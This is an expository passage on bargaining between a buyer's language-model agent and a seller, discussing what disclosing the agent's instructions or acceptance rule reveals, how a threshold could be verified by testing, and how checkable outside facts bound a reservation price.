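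The seller would learn more from the full instructions, such as whether the buyer has a deadline or has found another bicycle. The instructions may also contain the equivalent of the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that sharing source code can reveal private information before the other side has disclosed anything. They suggest separating the strategy code from the private information, or placing copies of both agents in a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything it shouldn't. A language-model agent's weights are already separate from its instructions, which helps, but the instructions often mix the limit with the bargaining strategy.

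The acceptance rule is the most useful disclosure for a seller who makes a single final offer, because he needs nothing else to choose his price. Proving the whole rule is hard because, as Lin and colleagues point out, Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can verify how arbitrary programs behave. A model with a limited context has a finite number of possible inputs, but far too many to test. Both sides could still agree on one fixed context and run the agent at every price from 40 to 100, which would prove its threshold in that context. A line of code that blocks payments above a set amount would prove a maximum in every context. But a principal who expects this test can choose a low threshold in advance, just as she could write a low limit.

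DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem therefore still applies to facts that an inspector can check, and some of these affect a reservation price. If another shop confirms that it will sell the buyer an identical bicycle for 60, the seller knows that she has no reason to pay him more than 60. He couldn't have learned this from her agent's weights.
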